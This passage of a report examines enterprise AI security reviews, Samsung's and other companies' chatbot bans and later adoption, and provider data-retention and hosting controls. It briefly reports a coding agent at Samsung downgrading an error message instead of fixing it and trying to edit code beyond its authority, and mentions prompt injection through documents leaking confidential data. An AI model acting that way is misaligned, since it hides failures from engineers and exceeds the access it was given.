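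The 82.9% is the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, not the share of projects delayed. A respondent whose company launched nineteen projects on time and one late could agree with it. The survey also did not separate projects that waited in a queue from those held up because the reviewer had found a serious flaw. Even if EMA had picked its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about six points either way.

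EMA also asked whether companies had deployed agents in a "diminished" state because of security concerns, for example with restricted permissions. For high-value projects, 42.8% of companies said this happened frequently and another 38.8% said occasionally, which add up to the widely quoted 81.6%. The 42.8% is more informative than the total because companies that had deployed agents had no plain "never" to choose. The nearest answer was "rarely", but choosing it also meant claiming that the company's review process was highly streamlined, which not every respondent would want to do.

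Steffen counts restrictions on agents as part of a "friction tax" on AI. EMA found that 27.0% of companies required a person to approve every action and 49.3% let agents act only within scopes approved in advance. Steffen attributes these limits to weak governance rather than deliberate design, but EMA asked only how much autonomy the agents had, not how much the companies had intended them to have. Both arrangements are close to what the six agencies recommend, so some of the friction Steffen describes comes from taking precautions.

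In *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026), Steffen calls security, governance and compliance the primary barriers to getting AI into production at the pace companies want. The survey supports this less than it appears to. Respondents chose their main bottlenecks from seven options, four of which concerned security reviews, audits or access to data. Those four received 65% of all mentions, but random choices would have given them 57%. Security reviews came first with 20.0% of mentions, not far ahead of infrastructure costs at 16.9%.

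Only two of the 152 respondents said that risk or compliance concerns had paused their AI initiatives. In this sample, worry delays and shrinks projects far more often than it stops a company's AI work. MarTech Series' *81% of Enterprises Report AI Initiatives Delayed, Scaled Back, or Abandoned* covers a survey of 228 leaders at companies with at least 5,000 employees, who blamed gaps in data permissions and governance. The survey was run by Transcend, another vendor, which sells software for determining whether a company may use a given piece of data. The 81% figure combines delays of any length with scaled-back and abandoned projects, so it doesn't show how many projects were stopped.

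### Managers want reviews to be faster and better

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business managers for Avanade, a technology consultancy that earns money when companies carry out AI projects. The managers came from 11 markets, according to Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026). All worked at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). Of these managers, 87% said their company needs to authorise AI projects faster to stay competitive. Within that group, 91% also said their company's way of approving, monitoring and controlling AI needs to be more effective. About 79% of all the managers therefore said both.

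Managers can consistently want both faster authorisation and better control. A review can be slow because the form sits in a queue and weak because the reviewer checks the wrong things, and fixing one problem need not worsen the other. Among all the survey's respondents, 87% want better approval and control, compared with 91% of the managers who want faster authorisation. If both figures come from the same question, as the wording suggests, the share is about 60% among managers who did not ask for more speed. Managers who want faster authorisation thus seem to worry more about control, though part of the gap may come from people who agree with most survey statements.

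Pogorelec reports that 45% of managers named governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% had lost track of what their AI was doing or was permitted to do. The article has no matching figures for companies that went slowly, so it is unclear how many of these problems came from haste.

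### When a review is worth the delay

A review pays for itself if it prevents more loss than the delay causes. In symbols, the condition is

Δp × L > C × t,

where Δp is the fall in the probability of a leak, L is the loss from a leak, C is what the project would earn per month and t is the delay in months.

Suppose the insurer's assistant is worth $200,000 a month, the review holds it for four months, and a leak would cost $5 million. The delay costs $800,000, so the review must lower the probability of a leak by at least

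$800,000 / $5,000,000 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points.

Suppose a security review delays a project by four months at a cost of $800,000, and a leak would cost $5 million. The review breaks even if it cuts the probability of a leak by 16 percentage points, for example from 20% to 4%. If the probability was only 10% to begin with, even a review that removed the risk completely would not justify the delay. If a leak would cost $50 million, a reduction of 1.6 points would be enough to break even.

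A review can prevent more loss than it costs and still run too long. Suppose each month of review costs $200,000 and a security incident would cost $5 million. Each extra month then has to cut the probability of an incident by at least four percentage points to cover its cost. If the first month cuts it by 12 points, the second by five, the third by two and the fourth by one, a four-month review prevents an expected loss of $1 million and costs $800,000, a gain of $200,000. A two-month review prevents an expected loss of $850,000 and costs $400,000, a gain of $450,000.

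The same calculation applies when a review shrinks a project. If the reviewer's conditions lower the assistant's value from $200,000 to $150,000 a month, the company loses $50,000 a month, and after 16 months it has lost as much as it would from the four-month delay. The conditions may still be worth it, since they lower the risk for as long as they are in place, but a company that counts only the delay will miss this cost.

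The harm from a delay is uncertain. Steffen argues that AI changes so fast that a system four months late may already be obsolete. But if the insurer can swap in a newer model, waiting might leave it with a better or cheaper assistant.

### A reviewer who answers only for leaks

The rule applies when the person deciding bears both the cost of delay and the cost of a leak. A security chief answers mainly for leaks, and so will give delay less weight. If the chief counts the cost of delay at a fifth of its real value, an extra month seems worthwhile when it cuts the probability of a leak by at least 0.8 percentage points, instead of four. In the example above, the chief would hold the assistant for all four months, which leaves the insurer $250,000 worse off than a two-month review. A chief who gives delay no weight would wait as long as more review could still reduce the risk.

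In EMA's survey, the security chief approves AI deployments at 47.4% of companies, and Steffen notes that the security function is also liable for breaches. Heonsiders this arrangement rational but thinks it causes much of the delay. That is plausible, but the paper does not compare delays at these companies with delays at the 35.5% where the head of IT or technology approves deployments.

The insurer can also be biased toward launching too soon. The claims department may pay little for a leak, so a cautious reviewer may offset its eagerness to launch. The $5 million covers only the insurer's own loss. Customers whose diagnoses become public suffer harm that the insurer never pays for, and counting that harm would justify a longer review.

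Reviewers also argue that a company that waits too long can still launch next month, but it cannot make medical reports private again once they are public. Nobody knows how much a review reduces the probability of a leak. A reduction of two percentage points would justify a delay of two weeks, and a reduction of 20 points would justify five months. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider current methods for testing agents so immature that reliable validation is nearly impossible. Until the methods improve, they advise organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

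This reply justifies caution, but not every delay. More time helps if the reviewer learns something or the engineers fix something, but not if a form just sits in a queue for six weeks. When the odds of an attack are unknown, it often makes more sense to limit the possible loss. An assistant that can open only letters without medical reports cannot leak a diagnosis from the other letters, however likely an attack is. The insurer could launch that version early and extend it later, as the agencies recommend.

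Holding a project back does not eliminate the risk either, because staff may use other tools in the meantime. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 31% of managers reported unapproved tools in use. Pogorelec quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications, and who said that "blocking access doesn't work". If the insurer's claims handlers spend the four months pasting letters into personal chatbot accounts, the review lowers the probability of a leak by less than the insurer thinks, and might raise it.

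## Why companies banned chatbots and later allowed them

In 2023 many employers responded to the risk of leaks by banning public chatbots. In 2024 OODA Loop, citing the network equipment maker Cisco, reported that 27% of organisations had done so at least temporarily. *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Apple restricted ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for some of its staff. Samsung Electronics and the bank JPMorgan Chase both forbade public chatbots but built their own assistants.

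### Samsung's leaks and its ban

Samsung at first blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces. On 11 March 2023 its semiconductor division lifted the block so that staff could become familiar with the technology. The division's main safeguard was a notice asking employees to be careful with internal information.

*Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023) reports that the division found three uploads of confidential material within 20 days. One employee pasted in the source code of a program that downloads measurement data from the chip plant, to find the cause of an error. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked for a more efficient version. The third recorded a meeting on a phone, transcribed it with an outside app, and had ChatGPT write the minutes. A ban on ChatGPT would have prevented that last step, but not the use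 of the transcription app.

The division then limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or about 170 English words. The limit makes it hard to paste in a whole program at once, but employees can still paste in a password or split a program across several prompts.

Jeong writes that the code became training data for OpenAI. OpenAI's rules allowed it to train on such text, but none of the reports on the case identifies an outsider who saw the code. ChatGPT could also expose one user's data to another without any training. CIO Dive reports that a separate software bug that month showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and leaked payment details of 1.2% of active subscribers to the paid version.

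On 28 April Samsung sent a memo to its consumer-device division, which makes phones and home appliances, banning ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Kim (2023) reports in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* that the ban covered computers, tablets and phones at work. Staff could still use chatbots elsewhere, but could not enter company information or personal information related to their work. Gordon (2023) reports in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* that staff could be fired for violations.

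According to The Japan Times, Samsung warned in the memo that the text was stored on outside servers, was difficult to retrieve and delete, and could be shown to other users. In a staff survey that April, 65% of respondents thought such tools posed a security risk. Samsung said the restriction would last only until the company had prepared security measures.

The three uploads had happened in the semiconductor division, which at first only limited chatbot use. The ban went to the consumer-device division, which was already blocking ChatGPT in March, according to Jeong. The memo may therefore have changed less than the headlines suggested, mainly extending the ban to other chatbots and spelling out the rules for phones and for use outside work.

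### Three years with in-house models

Samsung launched its own language model, Gauss, in November 2023 and presented it as a tool for writing e-mails, summarising and translating documents, and helping programmers through an assistant called code.i. A year later, about 60% of the software developers in Samsung's consumer-device division used code.i, and monthly use had quadrupled since launch, according to Samsung (2024). The division's staff went roughly half a year without an approved assistant, and much longer without approved access to an outside one.

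Samsung's semiconductor division built a separate tool, DS Assistant. Nam (2024) reports in *Samsung Electronics unveils generative AI Gauss2 to assist employees* that by November 2024 the division had gone from restricting ChatGPT and similar tools to prohibiting them. On 18 October 2024, an umbrella group of four Samsung unions wrote to the chairman, Lee Jae-yong, asking for "the world's best tools" and arguing that ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large companies, could deal with the security risks. The letter does not show how many employees agreed.

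In April and May 2026, Samsung's consumer-device division tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees and asked which they preferred. Digital Today reports that the company decided to limit access to staff who had completed security training. On 12 June, the division opened all three services to its employees. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung also kept Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems.

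The semiconductor division had already started in May 2026, when its chip design business, System LSI, gave software developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It later extended the tool to the design and checking of chips. *Samsung accelerates SoC design in South Korea with Claude, narrowing Qualcomm gap* (Jeong, 2026) describes a checking task that took two days, though engineers had expected it to take more than a month.

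The agent also made mistakes. According to TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*, it downgraded an error message instead of fixing the error, undid unrelated finished work and tried to edit code it had no authority to change. Samsung's engineers review everything the agent produces before anyone uses it.

In 2023 the semiconductor division investigated employees for giving source code to an outside model to debug and improve. By 2026 the division itself was using an outside model for similar work, through an account it had approved and with engineers checking the results.

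Reports differ on the semiconductor division's plans for other tools. Nam wrote on 11 June that the division had not settled a schedule. A day later, Song (2026) reported in *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'… Samsung, SK, LG* that the division was using Claude, wanted ChatGPT that month and expected Gemini by the end of the year. Song's version fits better with the agreement OpenAI announced on 21 June in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026). The agreement covers all Samsung Electronics employees in South Korea, including the chip engineers, and the consumer-device division's staff worldwide. It includes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

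### What had changed by 2026

Several things changed between the ban and the opening, and many of them could have influenced Samsung's decision.

| Change | When |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops training on API customers' data by default | By spring 2023 |
| OpenAI sells a business version with company-managed accounts | By October 2024 |
| Samsung unions ask for outside tools | October 2024 |
| Samsung agrees to work with OpenAI on memory chips | October 2025 |
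| Samsung's chairman calls for a company-wide shift to AI | January 2026 |
| Samsung makes security training a condition of access | May 2026 |
| Outside models improve, and rivals use them | Gradually |

Better contracts are a plausible reason companies later allowed chatbots, since Samsung's fears in the memo were about what happens to text on a provider's servers. A temporary ban made sense in spring 2023, when employers had few ready-made alternatives to the public chatbot. OpenAI was still working on a business version, and Gordon's article on Apple cites a report that a private version from Microsoft might cost ten times as much as the ordinary one.

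However, the unions could already ask for ChatGPT Enterprise by name in October 2024, 20 months before Samsung allowed chatbots. Contracts may have been necessary, but they do not explain why Samsung waited until 2026. They also address only part of the memo's concerns, because the text still goes to outside servers even if the provider promises not to train on it.

Security training is also a weak explanation for why Samsung later allowed chatbots, since the company could have offered it in 2023. Training is probably a stronger safeguard than the notice that preceded the three uploads, because employees can ignore a notice but must finish the course to get access. However, the reports on the pilot mention only tests of usefulness and a preference survey, not how many confidential uploads the 2,500 participants made. The reports therefore show that training is part of the new rules, but not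 that it reduced leaks.

Other safeguards were unfinished when the service opened. According to Herald Business, Samsung still planned to develop a security framework and detailed policies for different jobs. Song (2026), in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini*, reports that Samsung was also recruiting more people to manage AI security. In 2023 Samsung had said the restriction would last until security measures were ready. In 2026 Samsung opened the service with only some measures in place, which suggests it had become more willing to accept the remaining risk.

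Samsung said it opened access so that employees could choose the best tool for their work. A company would probably say this at a product launch anyway, so it reveals little about the internal debate. The timing fits pressure from senior leadership. Nam reports that the change followed a call by Lee for Samsung companies to use more outside AI, and Samsung was planning a two-day AI course for more than 50 company presidents that same month.

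Song attributes the change at South Korean chipmakers to a fear of falling behind. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, told Song that the security risks remain and that companies have decided the benefits justify accepting them. Companies could fear falling behind competitors that use chatbots even if those competitors gain little from them. By June 2026, LG Electronics, which competes with Samsung in televisions and home appliances, was among OpenAI's business customers. AI News' *Samsung opens ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex access after AI restrictions* (2026) cites a French survey in which 77% of the heads of mid-sized companies said their firms used generative AI, but only 17% of those users reported saving time.

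Better models probably mattered too, but it is hard to say how much. The two-day checking job became public in August, after Samsung had opened access, and its engineers may report successes more often than failures. The pilot compared three outside services with each other, but the reports do not mention a comparison with Gauss, which would have shown what staff lost under the ban.

Samsung also had commercial reasons to work with OpenAI, which needs its memory chips. Samsung SDS, another company in the group, resells ChatGPT Enterprise in South Korea. These ties may have helped OpenAI win such a large contract, but they are a weaker explanation for lifting the ban, because Samsung allowed Google's and Anthropic's services at the same time. Business deals can also follow adoption. In July 2026, Samsung SDS announced a partnership with Anthropic and Claude access for about 70,000 employees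 at 20 Samsung companies.

The expected gain seems to have decided which division went first. Some developers in the semiconductor division had a coding agent a month before the consumer-device division's official launch, though the semiconductor division should have come last if the sensitivity of the data had decided the order. Caution still shaped the project, since only a limited group had access and engineers checked the output.

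The dates suggest that Samsung allowed chatbots in 2026 because of management pressure and expected benefits. Contracts and training made the decision easier to approve. This is a judgement about one company, and several things changed there within a few months.

### JPMorgan, Italy and SK Hynix

JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT across the bank in February 2023, though it had not suffered a leak. A person familiar with the decision attributed it to normal controls on outside software, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023). In the previous section's terms, the bank restricted a product that had not yet been through its security review.

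In summer 2024 the bank introduced an assistant called LLM Suite. Fortune (2024) reports that about 50,000 of its 240,000 employees had access in July. By August the number had passed 60,000, or a quarter of the staff, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street’s AI productivity war* (2024). Employees type into the bank's own system, which passes their requests to an outside model. The first models came from OpenAI, whose chatbot the bank had restricted 18 months earlier.

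According to NBC DFW, Teresa Heitsenrether, who led the project, said JPMorgan did not want anyone to train a model on its data. FStech's *JPMorgan launches in-house AI chatbot as research analyst* reports that staff still could not use Claude, GPT or Gemini directly when LLM Suite launched. The bank had therefore kept its restriction on public tools and added an approved way to use the same kind of model.

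A new control more plausibly explains the change in policy at JPMorgan than at Samsung. The bank objected to software outside its usual controls, then brought a model inside them. Samsung spent the first years of its ban developing its own model, which is much harder than building a gateway, and took about 37 months to let its consumer-device division use outside models. JPMorgan's example suggests that a company can shorten a ban by controlling how staff access an outside model instead of trying to build a replacement. However, the two companies protect different secrets, and a chipmaker may have good reason to move more slowly than a bank.

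Italy's block on ChatGPT was a simpler case because the government authority stated what had to change. It blocked the service in spring 2023 over its handling of personal data and lifted the block a few weeks later, after OpenAI had met its demands. Samsung's memo mentioned only security measures in general, so neither employees nor suppliers could tell when the company had done enough.

SK Hynix, Samsung's main South Korean rival in memory chips, kept its restrictions longer. It had banned chatbots at work by May 2023, and in June 2026 Song reported that the company still restricted access to general outside AI agents. Its chief executive, Kwak No-jeong, said it was reviewing Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise. Kwak planned to begin with work unrelated to "national core technologies", which South Korea protects from leaking abroad.

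SK Hynix competes with Samsung and has access to the same business subscriptions, yet it has moved more slowly. This suggests that neither better contracts nor rivals' use of chatbots automatically ends a ban. Kwak's plan also separates whether staff may use an outside model from which information they may give it, two questions that a general ban combines.

### How a ban moves use out of sight

Employees still have a reason to use a chatbot after their company bans it. The Samsung engineer would still have needed to fix the broken program. If the office network blocks ChatGPT, an engineer can send the code to a home computer or photograph the screen with a phone, then ask the chatbot there. Samsung's 2023 rules forbade this, but a company ordinarily cannot see what employees type on their own devices.

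The semiconductor division found the three uploads while ChatGPT was available at work. If the employees had used personal phones at home, the division might never have found the uploads or learned which code had leaked. A ban can therefore reduce the number of leaks a company discovers by more than it reduces the number that happen.

Some employees obey a ban, and some would avoid AI without one. *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup data showing that nearly half of the workers who do not use AI have ethical objections or concerns about data privacy and security. The figure does not separate these two kinds of worry, but it suggests that the people who defy a ban are not a random sample of the staff. The most worried employees already avoid AI, so those who defy a ban may also be less careful about what they paste into a chatbot.

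US Census Bureau figures give a rough idea of how often workers use AI before their employers adopt it. Workers use AI at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms use it in a business function such as marketing. The gap grew from five points to nine when Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment. The most common tasks for generative AI were writing, document analysis and searching for information, and the first two often involve giving company text to a model.

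The five-point difference understates the number of firms where workers use AI and no business function does. Some firms have the opposite arrangement, with AI in a business function and no workers using it for their own tasks. If w is the share with worker use only and f the share with function use only, then

w − f = 23 − 18 = 5, so w = 5 + f.

If f were 3% of firms, for example, w would be 8%. Neither figure measures rule-breaking, because the figures include a lot of permitted use and probably miss much of the forbidden use. Many firms have no rule on chatbot use. The owner of a small shop who drafts letters with a chatbot may count as a worker using AI in a firm that has not adopted it, without breaking any rule. The person who answers the survey for a firm will not know about use that employees hide.

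Surveys of managers, such as Vanson Bourne's, in which 31% reported unapproved tools, also depend on what people know and admit. A company can measure some of this use directly by checking its network logs for visits to chatbot sites that aren't on its list of approved services. The logs miss phones on mobile connections, and they don't show what employees typed, so asking for a synonym looks the same as pasting in a client list. Software that inspects text before it leaves a computer can tell the two apart, but only on machines the company manages.

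Samsung's three uploads are real incidents, so they are better evidence than survey answers. But the employees misused ChatGPT while it was allowed, so the incidents do not show how many people evade a ban. They also cannot be used to calculate a leak rate, because the reports do not include how many employees were using ChatGPT or how many uploads the division missed.

For the use that logs cannot reach, a company can ask in a way that protects the person answering. Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then incriminates nobody. If 60% answer "yes", about 50 points come from the coin, and the true share of hidden users is

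(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20, or 20%.

The answers are still self-reports, but employees have less reason to lie. A company that ran this survey before a ban and again a few months later could estimate how much use had stopped and how much had moved elsewhere. The company would need a large staff because the coin tosses add random error.

### Leaks with and without a ban

Whether lifting a ban reduces leaks depends on how many people use the tools and how careful they are. Take a company with invented numbers. Under its ban, 400 employees secretly use personal chatbots, and each leaks an average of 0.5 confidential items a month. That makes

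400 × 0.5 = 200 leaks a month.

The company then offers an approved chatbot with training and supervision. It attracts 1,500 users, who leak 0.1 items each, while 50 people keep using their personal accounts as before:

1,500 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.5 = 150 + 25 = 175 leaks a month.

Lifting the ban prevents 25 leaks, even though almost four times as many people now use a chatbot. Changing a single number can overturn this result.

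| Change to the example | Leaks with the ban | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 175 |
| Supervised users leak 0.15 items each | 200 | 250 |
| Hidden users leak 0.3 items each | 120 | 165 |
| 150 people stay with personal accounts | 200 | 225 |
| Only 600 people use the approved chatbot | 200 | 85 |

The general rule is that lifting the ban reduces leaks when

s / h < (H₀ − H₁) / N,

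where s and h are the monthly leaks per supervised and per hidden user, H₀ and H₁ are the numbers of hidden users with and without the ban, and N is the number of supervised users. In the original example the right-hand side is 350 / 1,500, or about 0.23. Supervised users must therefore leak less than 23% as much as hidden ones. They leak 20% as much, so the company only just comes out ahead.

A popular approved tool can increase total leaks. With the original rates, the approved chatbot's advantage over the ban disappears once it has 1,750 users. Most of the new users were not leaking anything before, because they were obeying the ban or had no interest in chatbots. A company that counts only the hidden users who switched to the approved tool will miss the leaks from everyone else.

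The average rate among supervised users can also fall without anyone becoming more careful. If the approved tool attracts cautious employees who avoided chatbots during the ban, they lower the average even if those who used chatbots secretly paste as much as before. To find out whether supervision works, the company would have to track the same people before and after it began, which is difficult because the secret users were hiding their use during the ban.

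Counting leaks also treats them all as equally harmful. A company has more control over text in its own account than over text in an employee's personal one, so suppose a leak through the approved chatbot does half as much harm. Even if supervised users leak 0.15 items each, the total is then equivalent to

1,500 × 0.15 × 0.5 + 25 = 137.5 leaks through personal accounts,

well below the 200 under the ban. With a coding agent, the weighting may go the other way. An agent that can open a whole collection of source code can expose more in one mistake than an employee who pastes in a paragraph.

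Samsung's example suggests that a company could also keep the ban and offer an in-house model. If half of the 400 hidden users give up their personal accounts for it, leaks to outside providers fall to 100 a month, fewer than under either of the other policies. The company would have to pay to run a weaker tool, and data could still leak between colleagues. The in-house model also has to be good enough for employees to switch. If 380 of the 400 keep using their personal chatbots, it prevents only 10 leaks a month.

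## What contracts and private hosting protect

By the time Samsung moved to business subscriptions in 2026, providers were selling several controls against the leaks it had feared in 2023. Some are promises about what the provider does with the text, and others change where the text is stored or who can access it. Most have exceptions that appear only in the technical documentation.

### A promise not to train

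A promise not to train on customers' data, like the one OpenAI gives its API customers, prevents a future model from repeating a company's text to a stranger. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic never trains on retained data without the customer's express permission. Microsoft promises the same for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud service, including OpenAI's.

A provider that promises not to train on a customer's text may still store it. If an insurer sends 10,000 claim letters to a model, the provider may keep them all in its logs for a month, where an intruder could steal them or a court could order their release. The customer also has to trust the provider to keep its promise, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which documents it was trained on, and a model may have been trained on a letter it can't reproduce. The promise is credible mainly because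 a provider caught breaking it would lose business customers and face lawsuits.

### Zero data retention

Zero data retention leaves a provider with no stored customer data to lose in a break-in, but it covers only part of what a provider sells. OpenAI lists 28 entry points to its API, each for a different service, and 13 of them qualify. Most of the other 15 need to store data, such as uploaded files, saved conversations or queued jobs. A customer with zero retention can still use them, but OpenAI may then keep the data.

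Anthropic's zero-retention arrangement has similar gaps, and the company warns customers not to rely on the API to block features the arrangement doesn't cover. If a programmer at the insurer started uploading letters as stored files instead of sending them inside each request, the arrangement would no longer cover those letters, and no error message would appear. The arrangement also excludes the ordinary chat windows of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans.

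Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions for safety and legal reasons. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, and it always keeps the results of its automated safety checks. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI showed that a court order can override a promise to delete data. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused the news publishers' request to preserve all chats, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise those that users wanted deleted. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws. On 13 May, Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re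 OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. A court order in The New York Times' lawsuit suspended this for users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for API customers without zero retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The order exempted Enterprise and Edu customers and API customers with zero retention. Team was a business plan, so a business contract alone did not guarantee deletion.

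Enterprise customers were exempt because the court clarified on 27 May that the order did not cover them. OpenAI stored their text, so a different ruling could have covered it. OpenAI had no text to preserve for customers with zero retention. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) adds that employees who used personal accounts for work may have unknowingly put their employer's information under the legal hold.

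OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to store the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to preserve future logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers had named.

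The publishers also demanded chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld orders to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI complied. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business (the new name for Team) and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs.

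The 20 million chats all date from before the preservation order, so they came from logs OpenAI was keeping anyway. A company worried about court orders is safer with a provider that never stores its text than with one that promises to delete it later. Anthropic's zero-retention terms still allow any storage the law requires.

### Safety monitoring against zero retention

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep zero retention only on older models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to the later Fable and Mythos models.

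Anthropic's reason was that an attacker can spread a harmful project over many requests that each look innocent. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A provider that discards each request immediately cannot connect the two, and it has more trouble noticing when someone is using a customer's stolen login. Zero retention therefore protects the buyer's secrets but can make attacks on other people, and sometimes on the buyer, harder to catch.

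Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and saw "real risks to our business success" if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, announced a system that looks for patterns across requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI learns the type and severity of an alert, but its staff do not see the text.

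Anthropic later announced a similar design after working with more than 100 customers. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In this design, an automated system sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, but Anthropic can withdraw this option.

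OpenAI's promise of zero retention has conditions too. Its current terms let it withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. Its staff may then read text that its classifiers flag, where this is needed to investigate or prevent severe risks. A company that relies on zero retention should therefore check the terms again whenever it changes models.

### Zero retention in two business assistants

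Many companies reach a model through another firm's software, which adds a place where text can remain. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025) compares Salesforce's Agentforce, which works with customer records, with Microsoft Copilot, which works with a company's documents and e-mail. It defines a system's retention risk, R(S), as the likelihood that data persists in logs, caches or storage after processing, with an ideal value of 0.

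Before Agentforce sends a prompt to an outside provider such as OpenAI, Salesforce replaces names and identity numbers with placeholders. It then puts the real values back into the answer. Salesforce's contracts require the provider to erase the text after responding. Copilot runs OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own cloud, so OpenAI never receives the text. Shrivastava and Gupta conclude that both products achieve zero retention and that Copilot perhaps has a slight advantage in oversight.

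They worked from the vendors' documents and ran no tests, and their conclusion applies at most to the model provider. They acknowledge that Salesforce can record the original prompt and the answer in an audit trail. They also write that Microsoft discards Copilot chats after use. But kurtsh (2025) quotes Microsoft documentation that describes a stored activity history of each user's prompts and answers, and Microsoft publishes instructions for deleting it.

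R(S) may be close to 0 if S includes only the outside model, but it is close to 1 if S includes the whole assistant and either the audit trail or the activity history is on. A company may want these records because it needs them to investigate a leak, but it also has to protect the confidential text in them.

### Chosen countries and customer-held keys

Storing customer data in a chosen country mainly addresses the legal worry about sending it abroad. It does little to prevent theft, since an intruder with a stolen password can read a file wherever it is stored.

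OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, at a 10% surcharge for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. In seven of the ten, including South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, it stores text locally but may process it elsewhere. A Korean chipmaker that must keep a design in the country could choose the Korean region and still send the design abroad. Similarly, under Azure's "Global" option, Microsoft stores data in the customer's chosen area but may process prompts wherever the model runs.

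Customer-held encryption keys protect stored text. Without the key, someone who copies the provider's disks gets only scrambled data, and the customer can withdraw the key at any time. OpenAI offers this as Enterprise Key Management, and Azure offers it for stored files and message histories, except in some preview features. The provider's systems must still decrypt the text while the model works on it. Keys also do not stop a thief who logs in as an employee, because the system decrypts the text for any valid account.

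### Private hosting

Companies use the term "private hosting" both for a model in a rented cloud account and for one in their own building. On Azure, Microsoft runs the model and OpenAI cannot see the prompts, but the customer still has to trust Microsoft. By default, Microsoft may store a sample of the prompts and answers that its abuse monitoring flags so that employees can review them. Microsoft turns off this storage and human review only for customers who apply and are approved, and applicants typically need a managed enterprise contract. Automated checks continue for these customers, and if the checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again.

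Switching cloud providers does not avoid Anthropic's 30-day retention rule either, because the rule applies wherever a customer uses the covered models. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the cloud provider keeps the retained text instead of sending it to Anthropic.

If a company runs a model on its own machines, no one can obtain its data through a model provider, though a court can still order the company to hand over its own logs.

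Hosting does not change how a model treats the text it reads, so a hidden instruction in a claim letter can work whether the model runs on the insurer's own servers or a provider's. Yang and Zhu derived an upper limit on leaks through a model's answers, and that limit is also the same wherever the model runs. They cite experiments in which prompt injection led models to disclose confidential company information. Private hosting could raise this risk if it makes a company confident enough to connect more files to the model.

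### File permissions

An internal assistant needs rules about which files it may open for each user. Microsoft says Copilot searches only content that the current user may already access, and returns text from an encrypted file only if the user has the right to view it. This stops a junior employee from using the assistant to reach the board's papers. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* notes that Microsoft's labels and encryption have limits for some outside data that agents and connectors bring in.

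If a salary spreadsheet is in a folder open to all staff, the assistant is allowed to show it to any employee who asks, and neither these rules nor private hosting prevents that. Microsoft supplies controls against oversharing, but the company still has to do the slow work of deciding who needs access to each folder.

### What a buyer can check

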